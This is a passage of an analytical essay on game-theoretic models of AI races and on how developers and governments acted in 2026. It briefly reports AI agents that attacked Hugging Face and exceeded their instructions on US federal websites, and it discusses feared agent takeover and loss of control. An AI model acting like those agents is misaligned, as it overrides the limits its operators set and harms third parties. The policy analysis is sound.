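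If *D* rises to 1,000, the leader expects −193 and the follower −200. The leader is still ahead by 7, so the states deploy as early as before, although the suicide region now extends to 251.25. In Powell's terms, a state that could gain a system worth 10 has a resolve of about 8 percent when *D* is 100 and less than 1 percent when *D* is 1,000. In both cases the state deploys at a 20 percent risk, so its tolerance for disaster does not affect its decision.

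Waiting would make the system safer, because *π* rises with the time spent on safety research, but neither state can count on having that time because its rival may deploy first. Tan also concludes that a "warning shot", a limited accident that convinces everyone that a disaster would be worse than they had thought, would not slow the race by itself. Such an accident might also lower their estimate of *π*, but this would affect the decision only slightly. If *π* fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the value at which states start to deploy would rise only from 1.25 to 2.5.

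Sharing the prize has a much larger effect. In the example, a disaster hurts both states, so their combined payoff from deployment is positive only if the system is worth more than 51.25. If the follower were guaranteed about 49 percent of the value, neither state would prefer to lead until the system was worth 51.25. A penalty on the leader alone could have the same effect, but it would have to be 200, twice the loss either state suffers in a disaster.

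### The saviour premium

So far each state has expected its rival's system to be as safe as its own. Now let a state believe that its own system would be safe with probability *π*₁ and its rival's with probability *π*₂. With *S* at zero, the advantage of leading becomes

*π*₁*V* − *I* + (*π*₁ − *π*₂)*D*.

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium, which is the reduction in expected harm that a state thinks it can achieve by deploying before a more dangerous rival does.

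Even a small difference in trust can matter. Suppose a state thinks its own system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 79 percent chance. If *D* is 50, the value at which the state would rather lead falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If *D* is 100, it falls to zero, and the state would deploy a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. A greater fear of disaster therefore speeds up a developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's.

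The effect reverses for a developer that trusts its rival more than itself. If it gives its own system an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 81 percent, it prefers to follow until the value reaches 2.5 when *D* is 100, or 13.75 when *D* is 1,000. But each side can easily believe that it is the more careful one, in which case both hurry.

### Matching the most reckless developer

In Tan's model a state either deploys or waits. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, instead lets developers choose how tightly to restrain their AI. Looser restraints make a system stronger, but nobody knows how strong a system can be before it causes a disaster. The least restrained system sets the risk for everyone. If no disaster happens, the developers compete for a prize, and developer *i* wins with probability

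*x*ᵢ^*α*/(*x*₁^*α* + *x*₂^*α* + …),

where *x*ᵢ is the strength of its system and *α* measures how much a small lead in strength improves the odds. Winning is worth *v*, losing is worth 0 and disaster is worth −1.

A developer whose restraints are tighter than a rival's has no reason to keep them that tight, even if it barely cares about winning. Loosening them to the rival's level improves its chance of winning and adds no danger, because the rival's system already sets the risk. So in equilibrium all developers choose the same level of restraint, even if some value victory far more than others.

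A shared level of risk will last only if no developer wants to exceed it. The developer with the most to gain from winning, relative to its fear of disaster, is the most tempted to do so. If that developer is content to stay at the shared level, the others are too, so it alone determines which levels can last.

Polborn works through a case in which risk rises in proportion to strength. With two developers, the lowest risk of disaster that can last is

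*αv*/(*αv* + 4 + 2*v*),

where *v* is the value of winning to the more reckless one. Let *v* be 0.1, which corresponds to a resolve of about 9 percent. If *α* is 3, the risk is 6.7 percent. If *α* is 30, so that a slight lead almost decides the contest, the risk is 42 percent. Both developers run it for a prize worth a tenth of what disaster would cost them.

Greater tolerance for disaster gives a developer no advantage in this model. For example, two developers might both value the prize at *v* = 0.1, with *α* = 3. If one comes to value it at 0.2, its resolve rises from 9 to 17 percent, the other developer matches it, and the risk of disaster rises from 6.7 to 12 percent. Each still has an even chance of winning if they survive. The less tolerant developer's expected payoff falls from −0.02 to −0.076. The more tolerant developer's expected payoff is −0.032, but it would have been about 0.027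 if both had kept their resolve at 9 percent. In Powell's auction, by contrast, the more tolerant state outlasts its rival.

These are the best cases. It is also always an equilibrium for every developer to be completely reckless, because a developer that tightened its restraints alone would lose strength without making anyone safer.

A race between two developers can be more dangerous than a race among many. The table gives the lowest risk that can persist when winning is worth 0.1 to the most reckless developer.

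| Number of developers | Lowest lasting risk, *α* = 3 | Lowest lasting risk, *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

With more competitors, a slightly stronger system is less likely to decide who wins, while death is just as bad. Polborn's own graphs show a steeper fall, to 2.6 and 21 percent with ten developers. But the formula behind them tests only whether a developer would gain from a slightly stronger system. At those levels, one developer could still gain by building a much stronger system than the other nine.

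Whether adding competitors reduces the danger depends on how the model adds them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms increases the danger, because the firms spend more of the total on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though building AGI has a negative expected value. These findings agree with the 2013 result on extra teams, so Polborn's earlier finding is a weak argument for encouraging more companies to join the race.

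### When a joint pause becomes possible

Neither Tan's states nor Polborn's developers can agree to stop. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, asks what happens if both sides can choose to pause. Winning the race is worth *W*, losing it costs *W*, and a disaster costs *D*. If anyone builds the AI, there is a probability *q* that the winner loses control of it. If both build it, each is equally likely to win. The first player's payoffs are then:

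| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pauses** | 0 | −(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* |
| **Player builds** | (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* | −*qD* |

If the rival builds, building is always better than pausing, because the disaster is equally likely either way and the player at least has a chance of winning. If the rival pauses, building is better only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*. The two are equal at

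*q* = *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when the chance of disaster is below this crossover and a Stag Hunt when it is above, because each side would then pause if it expected the other to pause. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the crossover is 1 percent. Hunter Ash argued that deterrence could not work unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%", which is correct only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

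The crossover between the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt is given by Powell's formula for resolve, with the loss from submitting set to zero. A player who breaks a joint pause gives up a safe status quo, and its rival's victory does not affect that choice. So in this model, fear of losing, however strong, cannot turn a Stag Hunt back into a Prisoner's Dilemma. It can still make trust harder, because it makes pausing alone a worse outcome.

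Whether a pause can last depends on the side that is more tolerant of disaster. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 percent and both sides value winning at 1. State A puts the loss from disaster at 9 and state B puts it at 99, so A gains from building alone if the risk is below 10 percent, and B only if it is below 1 percent. B would honour a joint pause, but A would break it, since building alone is worth 0.5 to A. B can foresee this, so it builds too, despite its greater fear of disaster.

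Abraham, Kavner and Moon reach a similar conclusion in a RAND report, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, as Tan summarises it, safe development by both sides becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, extends a model of the race between states to risks that accumulate over time, and finds that these risks could also create conditions for cooperation.

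These results hold only if decision-makers think disaster is much worse than victory is good. A commenter on the blog post doubted this, arguing that building advanced AI quickly could let an individual live almost forever instead of dying of old age. Someone who believed that would have a very large *W* and would find a pause attractive only if the risk were much higher.

A joint pause can also fail because nobody expects it. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) imagines two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If either neighbour's candle would burn down the whole house, each may as well light one when the other does. It would be sensible for neither to light one, but they may have got into the habit when the candles were smaller and less dangerous. Conitzer suggests that AI developers could similarly carry on out of habit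 as they move to systems that design their own successors.

### Why the models disagree

Tan attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider states that have not yet started to race, whereas Tan's states are already racing and each assumes the other will continue. The timing does differ, but two assumptions that come with it matter more. In Tan's basic model, yielding does not change the risk, and the two states cannot choose to wait together. The harm from disaster cancels out only because the model makes both assumptions.

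Without the first assumption, the saviour premium can be negative. Suppose that a state's withdrawal would give its rival time to finish the safety work, raising the probability that the rival's system is safe from 0.8 to 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, the state then prefers to lead only if the system is worth more than 20 when *D* is 100, and more than 188.75 when *D* is 1,000. The prospect of disaster deters the state again, and a worse disaster deters it more.

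Tan uses nuclear deterrence as a contrast, citing Powell's work. If a state that waits is safe, its payoff from waiting is zero, and it attacks only when *V* exceeds

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*,

where *π* is now the chance that its first strike destroys the enemy's weapons. With the same numbers as before, this is 26.25, and it rises with *D*. Strictly speaking, this describes a deliberate first strike and not brinkmanship, but the contrast holds for both, because yielding in a crisis also removes most of the danger.

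In what Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, yielding removes only part of the danger. In their model, a state that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses has none but is less likely to win. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides did the same thing, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. With their values for the other parameters, the leader is better off pausing even if the laggard races. Its chance of winning falls to 62 percent, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent. The laggard is better off racing. Both states fear catastrophe equally, but the leader pauses because it still has a good chance of winning without the risk.

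In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) relax both assumptions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, and either can pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a smaller rate *β* as its rival's AI improves.

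Their result depends on the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced, adjusted for how that rate changes over time. If this adjusted rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing at top speed is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between these limits, the firms may do either. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and safety research at half the firms' top speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to 90 percent of their top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller danger is enough to restrain the firms.

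The prospect of a shared disaster deters firms from racing in this model because a leader that pauses makes both firms safer, at least until its rival catches up. The rival may then prefer to pause too, since it also loses everything in a disaster. But in the middle range, each firm's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. A leader that slowed down against a rival determined to race would lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety.

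The two models also reach different conclusions about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that information could make a race more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain when firms can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. The conclusions probably differ because firms in the earlier model choose their level of safety once, so learning about a rival can only change how much risk they take. In the later model, firms can keep adjusting their speed, so each can also pause on the condition that the other does, which requires seeing whether it has.

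### When an AI race is Chicken

In the blog post's model, two developers together are no more dangerous than one, so pausing while the rival builds is always the worst outcome and the race is never Chicken. Suppose instead that close competition adds to the danger, as in the earlier example of Chicken between developers, so that the risk of disaster is 5 percent if one developer races and 25 percent if both do. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, and let each developer be equally likely to win if both race.

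| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player pauses** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **Player races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −2.25, −2.25 |

A developer that builds alone expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5. One that pauses while its rival builds expects 0.95 × (−1) − 0.05 × 9 = −1.4. If both race, victory and defeat cancel out on average, and each expects −0.25 × 9 = −2.25. Each would rather pause and lose than have both race, so the game is Chicken.

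The race is a game of Chicken only if the risk from a single developer is below the 10 percent crossover, so that someone would want to build alone, and the risk from two is high enough that yielding is better than racing side by side. If the risk from one developer is 5 percent, the risk from two has to exceed about 15.6 percent. If the risk from two is between 5 and about 15.6 percent, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

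For an AI race to be a game of Chicken, two projects would have to do more than twice the damage of one. If each of two developers independently had a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be 9.75 percent, slightly less than double. Conitzer analyses a similar game, first with risks that add up and then with risks that do not. Depending on the size of the risk, the result is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game in which each side does best to pause whatever the other does, but never Chicken. To produce Chicken, the competition itself would have to make developers more careless. *Against racing to AGI* argues that it does, but nobody has measured whether the effect is large enough.

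If the risks are 5 and 25 percent, tolerance for disaster strongly affects what a developer should do. The next table keeps the value of winning at 1 and losing at −1, and changes only how bad disaster is.

| Cost of disaster | Resolve | Best move if the rival pauses | Best move if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 4.75 | Above 35% | Race | Race |
| 4.75 to 19 | 10% to 35% | Race | Pause |
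| More than 19 | Below 10% | Pause | Pause |

Suppose disaster has a payoff of −4 for A and −9 for B, so their resolve is 40 and 20 percent, and each knows the other's payoffs and resolve. A will race whatever B does. B knows this and pauses, so A's expected payoff is 0.75 and B's is −1.4. The side more tolerant of disaster wins, as the simplest account of brinkmanship predicts. But if B's resolve is also 40 percent, both race, the risk of disaster is 25 percent, and each has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if both had paused.

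Two developers that each put the harm from a disaster at 9 can still both end up racing, as in any game of Chicken, because each should race if it thinks the other is less than 37 percent likely to do so.

A developer has a reason to yield only if it expects its rival to slow down afterwards. A developer that wants its rival to yield therefore has to seem both determined to continue and likely to be careful once the rival has yielded. Skipping safety tests might show determination, but it would make it harder to believe that the developer would be careful later.

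### Spending safety on speed

The risks in these games are fixed, but in practice safety research can reduce them. Developers may then take chances they would previously have avoided, as drivers might go faster in a car with better brakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when this makes a race more dangerous overall.

In their model, two states gradually learn about a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. Winning is worth 0, disaster is worth −1, and losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is the enmity between the states. Powell's formula gives a resolve of *e*, so greater enmity makes a state more tolerant of disaster. Greater enmity never reduces the danger in this model.

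In one of their examples, one state starts ahead of the other and enmity is 0.3. If the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17 percent, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard can hold back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, the leader can also hold back, and even when the two are level they use only the weaker version. So an advance that cut the risk from 21 to 16 percent would make the race more dangerous overall, because it would tempt both states to use the version they had been avoiding.

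Once both states are deploying the most powerful version, every further safety improvement reduces the danger, because neither state can respond by deploying a more powerful one. Stafford and colleagues find that this point comes sooner when enmity is high, because hostile states take the larger risk anyway. Safety advances are therefore more likely to increase the danger between moderate rivals that have been holding back. These results assume that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium available.

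Enmity also affects whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one. A laggard that does not much mind losing, or has little chance of winning, tends to wait. A hostile laggard with a usable technology may cut corners because it sees no other way to win, so the danger falls if it catches up. A leader that pulls ahead to make itself safer could therefore make such a rival more reckless.

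*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support for this. In its simplified race, unsafe development earned more points in every round but built up a risk of losing everything at the end. Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, so safety was the better joint policy once the risk exceeded about 13 percent. Players chose unsafe development more often when they had fallen behind. But each player risked only their own points, so the experiment did not test whether a player who was behind would be as willing to risk a disaster that also struck their rival.

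## How AI developers and governments have acted

Brinkmanship between AI developers would leave public evidence. A developer might advertise its willingness to run risks, and a rival might then back down because it could see that the first would not. Developers in a Stag Hunt would instead offer to hold back if the others did. In 2026 the leading companies made several such offers and sometimes paused on their own, but there is little sign that any of them used the danger to frighten a rival.

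### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied regardless of what other developers did, but Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

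Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

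Anthropic reasoned as a developer that distrusts its rivals. It expected that the danger would remain if it withdrew, and it did not claim that it could outlast its rivals or scare them into stopping.

Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also wrote that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to prove that the risk was high. Some of the protections it might need were more than any single company could provide. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible."

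In place of the old promise, Anthropic made commitments that depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads all its competitors | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay until it can |
| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

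The promises to delay do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in many of the models. The commitment to match careful competitors also requires strong evidence about all of them. If each of four rivals independently had an 80 percent chance of meeting the standard and proving it, the chance that all four would do so would be 41 percent. Still, a player in a Stag Hunt would offer the same promise to be careful if others are. Anthropic kept the appendix on competitors in the July version of the policy.

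### Pauses that nobody had to match

OpenAI slowed down that summer without waiting for its rivals. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its coming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on the model until it had the right safeguards, as its safety framework required.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for the newest models it meant to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the evidence about Astra and an incident in which its AI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article for the Chinese news service Yicai, adds that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold after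 other work had resumed. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would increase the computing needed for the work it monitored by about 20 percent.

OpenAI paused training again in late September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal websites. In one case, the agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to its November post *Managing frontier AI risk*.

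OpenAI paused because its own systems had misbehaved, and it stayed in the race, so these pauses do not look like swerving in a game of Chicken. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that a new model would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones. Liu also reported that online commenters suspected a safety pause could be a marketing device or an excuse for a disappointing training run. Outsiders have trouble telling whether safety is the real reason for a pause. But OpenAI's investors were already unhappy that its revenue was growing more slowly than Anthropic's, so a real delay would have been costly.

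Meta did not follow OpenAI's lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the real danger was a few companies controlling AI. Someone who holds that view has no reason to back down when a rival takes risks, or to copy a rival's caution. In September, Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with other laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, thought such an agreement might be hard to reach.

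In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet. He unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He wrote that limiting the pace of development would require coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. The companies would need government support because some forms of coordination raise legal problems.

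Anthropic then acted by itself after all, delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei explaining that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

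So developers have been more willing to slow down alone than Anthropic's reasoning in February might suggest. But a company with a three-month lead can pause for six weeks and still be ahead. None of these pauses was long enough to show whether a developer would give up its place in the race.

### What the estimates of risk reveal

Amodei and Altman have kept building AI despite the risks they acknowledge. Amodei puts the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, but his decision to continue doesn't show that his resolve is at least that high, because the danger might be nearly as great without Anthropic.

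The earlier formula for withdrawing from a race shows how large the error could be. Suppose a developer sure of winning carries on at a risk *r*, and would expect its rival to run a risk *q* if it withdrew. Its resolve must then be at least

(*r* − *q*)/(1 − *q*).

If *r* is 10 percent, the developer's resolve is at least 10 percent when *q* is zero, but could be as low as 1.1 percent when *q* is 9 percent. A general estimate of the danger from AI gives neither *r* nor *q*, because it covers every developer's systems together.

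A company's resolve is also hard to infer from its policies. Anthropic promises regular reports on the overall level of risk and on whether the benefits justify it. But the standard in its commitments about competitors is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it sets no maximum probability. A rival could not tell from the policy how much risk Anthropic would accept before stopping.

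In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also objects to treating the risk as a fixed number. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" and argues that developers can make the risks very small by choosing well. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not be first. This resembles the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium, which can make both sides hurry.

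The researcher Eli Lifland doubts that good choices by American companies would be enough. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would have the United States first pause AI research to show China that it was serious. Unlike brinkmanship, which sends such a signal by creating danger, the pause would send it by giving up progress. The United States would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

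### Washington and Beijing

American officials have mostly talked about winning. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. The government's AI action plan that year had "Winning the Race" in its title. President Trump has since written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall et al.).

In September 2026 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about AI dangers and coordinate efforts to keep AI safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," because it was leading China by a lot and meant to stay ahead. Condon reports that Trump thinks fears about AI are overblown, so the remark, though it sounds bold, does not show that he is willing to accept a danger he believes is real.

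The two governments also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline does not limit what either side may build, but it could help if a runaway system in one country caused damage in the other, because the first country's government could explain that it had not ordered an attack. It might also give each side better evidence of the other's accidents, which rivals need more if they want joint restraint than if they want to outlast each other.

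The US government has acted less single-mindedly than its officials' speeches suggest. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, at one point letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Even strict export controls would differ from brinkmanship, because they slow a rival by taking away resources it needs, whether or not it is afraid. They are closer to what Schelling called brute force.

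Chinese leaders have publicly emphasised cooperation on AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for it. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." This is decent evidence of China's public position but weaker evidence of its plans, since a government trying to catch up quietly would also talk about cooperation.

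### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* sets out four assumptions behind the view that a country should race:

- AGI can be built soon.
- Whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is racing already or soon will be.

Advocates add that AI could cure diseases and make people richer, so getting it sooner is better. They also argue that slowing down would do little for safety, because researchers learn the most from the most capable systems and may need them to do some of the research. If AI begins to speed up its own development, a small lead could become an enormous one.

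The argument about safety research was stronger a few years ago. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

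The security argument depends on how long a lead would last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If that trend continued, a country that gave up safety rules for speed would soon lose its lead as well. Advocates of deregulation can answer that self-improving AI would make even a few months' lead decisive, and the past trend cannot rule this out.

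Abiri also notes that the companies making this case gain from lighter regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the American government in March 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." The company's interest is a reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

*Against racing to AGI* represents the view of racing's advocates as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0. Racing is better whatever the rival does. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that a country's choice can affect its rival's. If the United States thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will race if it holds back, and a 90 percent chance if it races, then holding back is worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and racing is worth 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2. So restraint can be the better choice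 even with the advocates' own payoffs. If the chances were 30 and 80 percent, racing would be better, at 2.4 to 2.1, so the better choice depends on how much one country's decision influences the other's.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates' main assumptions and argue that these make racing self-defeating. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the advantage would have to include a way to defeat its nuclear forces. It would also have to arrive suddenly, or other states would have time to catch up or intervene.

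A rival that understood all this would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. First, the rival might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. Second, the project might stay secret, but its energy use, supply chains and staff would be hard to hide. Third, the rival might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

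Spying adds to the problem. The project will not produce a lasting lead if the rival can steal its results, but preventing theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the system it had built. A sudden leap in the system's abilities would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and losing control of a system that could defeat any army would endanger its owner as much as anyone else. Even a controlled system could give a company or a few officials the means to seize power at home. Katzke and Futerman therefore doubt that such a project could protect liberal democracy.

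They conclude that states face a Stag Hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In one of their examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back if it thought the chance of China building was below 10 percent.

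How much trust a state needs depends heavily on the payoffs. In that example, the United States has to be more than 90 percent sure that China will hold back. The paper also gives a payoff table in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, both racing is worth 1, and holding back alone is worth 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it is at least 11 percent sure that the other will, and that much trust would be much easier to build.

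The argument works best against people who want to race out of fear, because Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive. A government that wanted to dominate others might race even if no rival was racing. And if living under a rival's complete control is as bad as losing control of AI, as in their example, a government gains nothing by yielding, and its resolve under Powell's formula is 100 percent.

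### Sabotage and the return of nuclear danger

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack could prevent conflict. They call this deterrence by sabotage "mutual assured AI malfunction". Under this arrangement, a state that wanted sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable its project, so it would have less reason to pursue one.

"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe steps that a state could take to stop a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it secretly, for instance by interfering with training runs, or openly launch cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies. If these failed, it could bomb the data centres. Further escalation would mean a wider conflict.

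Of these steps, bombing a nuclear power's data centres comes closest to brinkmanship in the original sense. The strike might be deliberate, but neither side could be sure of controlling the retaliation.

Whether such a threat is believable depends on what the attacker expects to happen if it does nothing. Suppose state B values continued parity with state A at 0, A's lasting dominance at −150 and nuclear war at −200. Bombing A's data centres carries a 10 percent risk of nuclear war. If there is no war, it has an even chance of stopping the project. Let *x* be the chance that the project would otherwise give A lasting dominance. Waiting is worth −150*x*, and attacking is worth

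−20 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 150*x* = −20 − 67.5*x*.

B should attack only if *x* is above about 24 percent. That threshold would fall to 13 percent if bombing were sure to stop the project, and rise to 48 percent if bombing had only a one-in-five chance of stopping it. A could therefore weaken B's threat by spreading its computers across many sites or hiding copies of its work.

The threshold also shows why detection matters. Large data centres are easy to find, but tests of AI abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments could estimate very different values of *x* for the same data centre. B may start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it overestimates the danger, while the threat fails when it is needed if B underestimates it.

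A clear red line would help, but it is hard to draw. Both sides can see an invading army cross a border, whereas an AI company might gradually hand over more of its research to its own models, with no obvious day on which the work became intolerable. If B draws the line early, it has to threaten to risk nuclear war over something that looks harmless, and A may not believe it. If B waits until AI is plainly improving itself very fast, the threat is easier to believe, but B may have little time to carry it out, and A would have a reason to rush through the last stage before B could react.

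Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that seemed harmless. They say policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a preventive war, but also less likely to take precautions. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it could see that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They also cite replies to Hendrycks and colleagues, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

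An AI race could make nuclear crises more dangerous even if nobody attacked a data centre. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would raise the stakes in the dispute over the island, which already worries both governments. States falling behind might let AI take part in launch decisions, which would add to autonomous risk.

AI might also help a state find enemy submarines or build a near-perfect missile defence. Either would leave the other side without a secure second-strike force, making a crisis less like Chicken and more like the surprise-attack problem that Ellsberg studied. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such efforts, but they warn that the fear that they might succeed could by itself make governments quick to fire.

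If states could monitor each other's AI projects closely enough to enforce a red line, they could also verify an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project because it would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the wider economy. Rendall and colleagues are less confident that this would last, since better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence with widely available computers. Neither inspectors nor bombers would then know where to look. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if every other agreement failed, because whoever built superintelligence first would be more likely to know how to align it.
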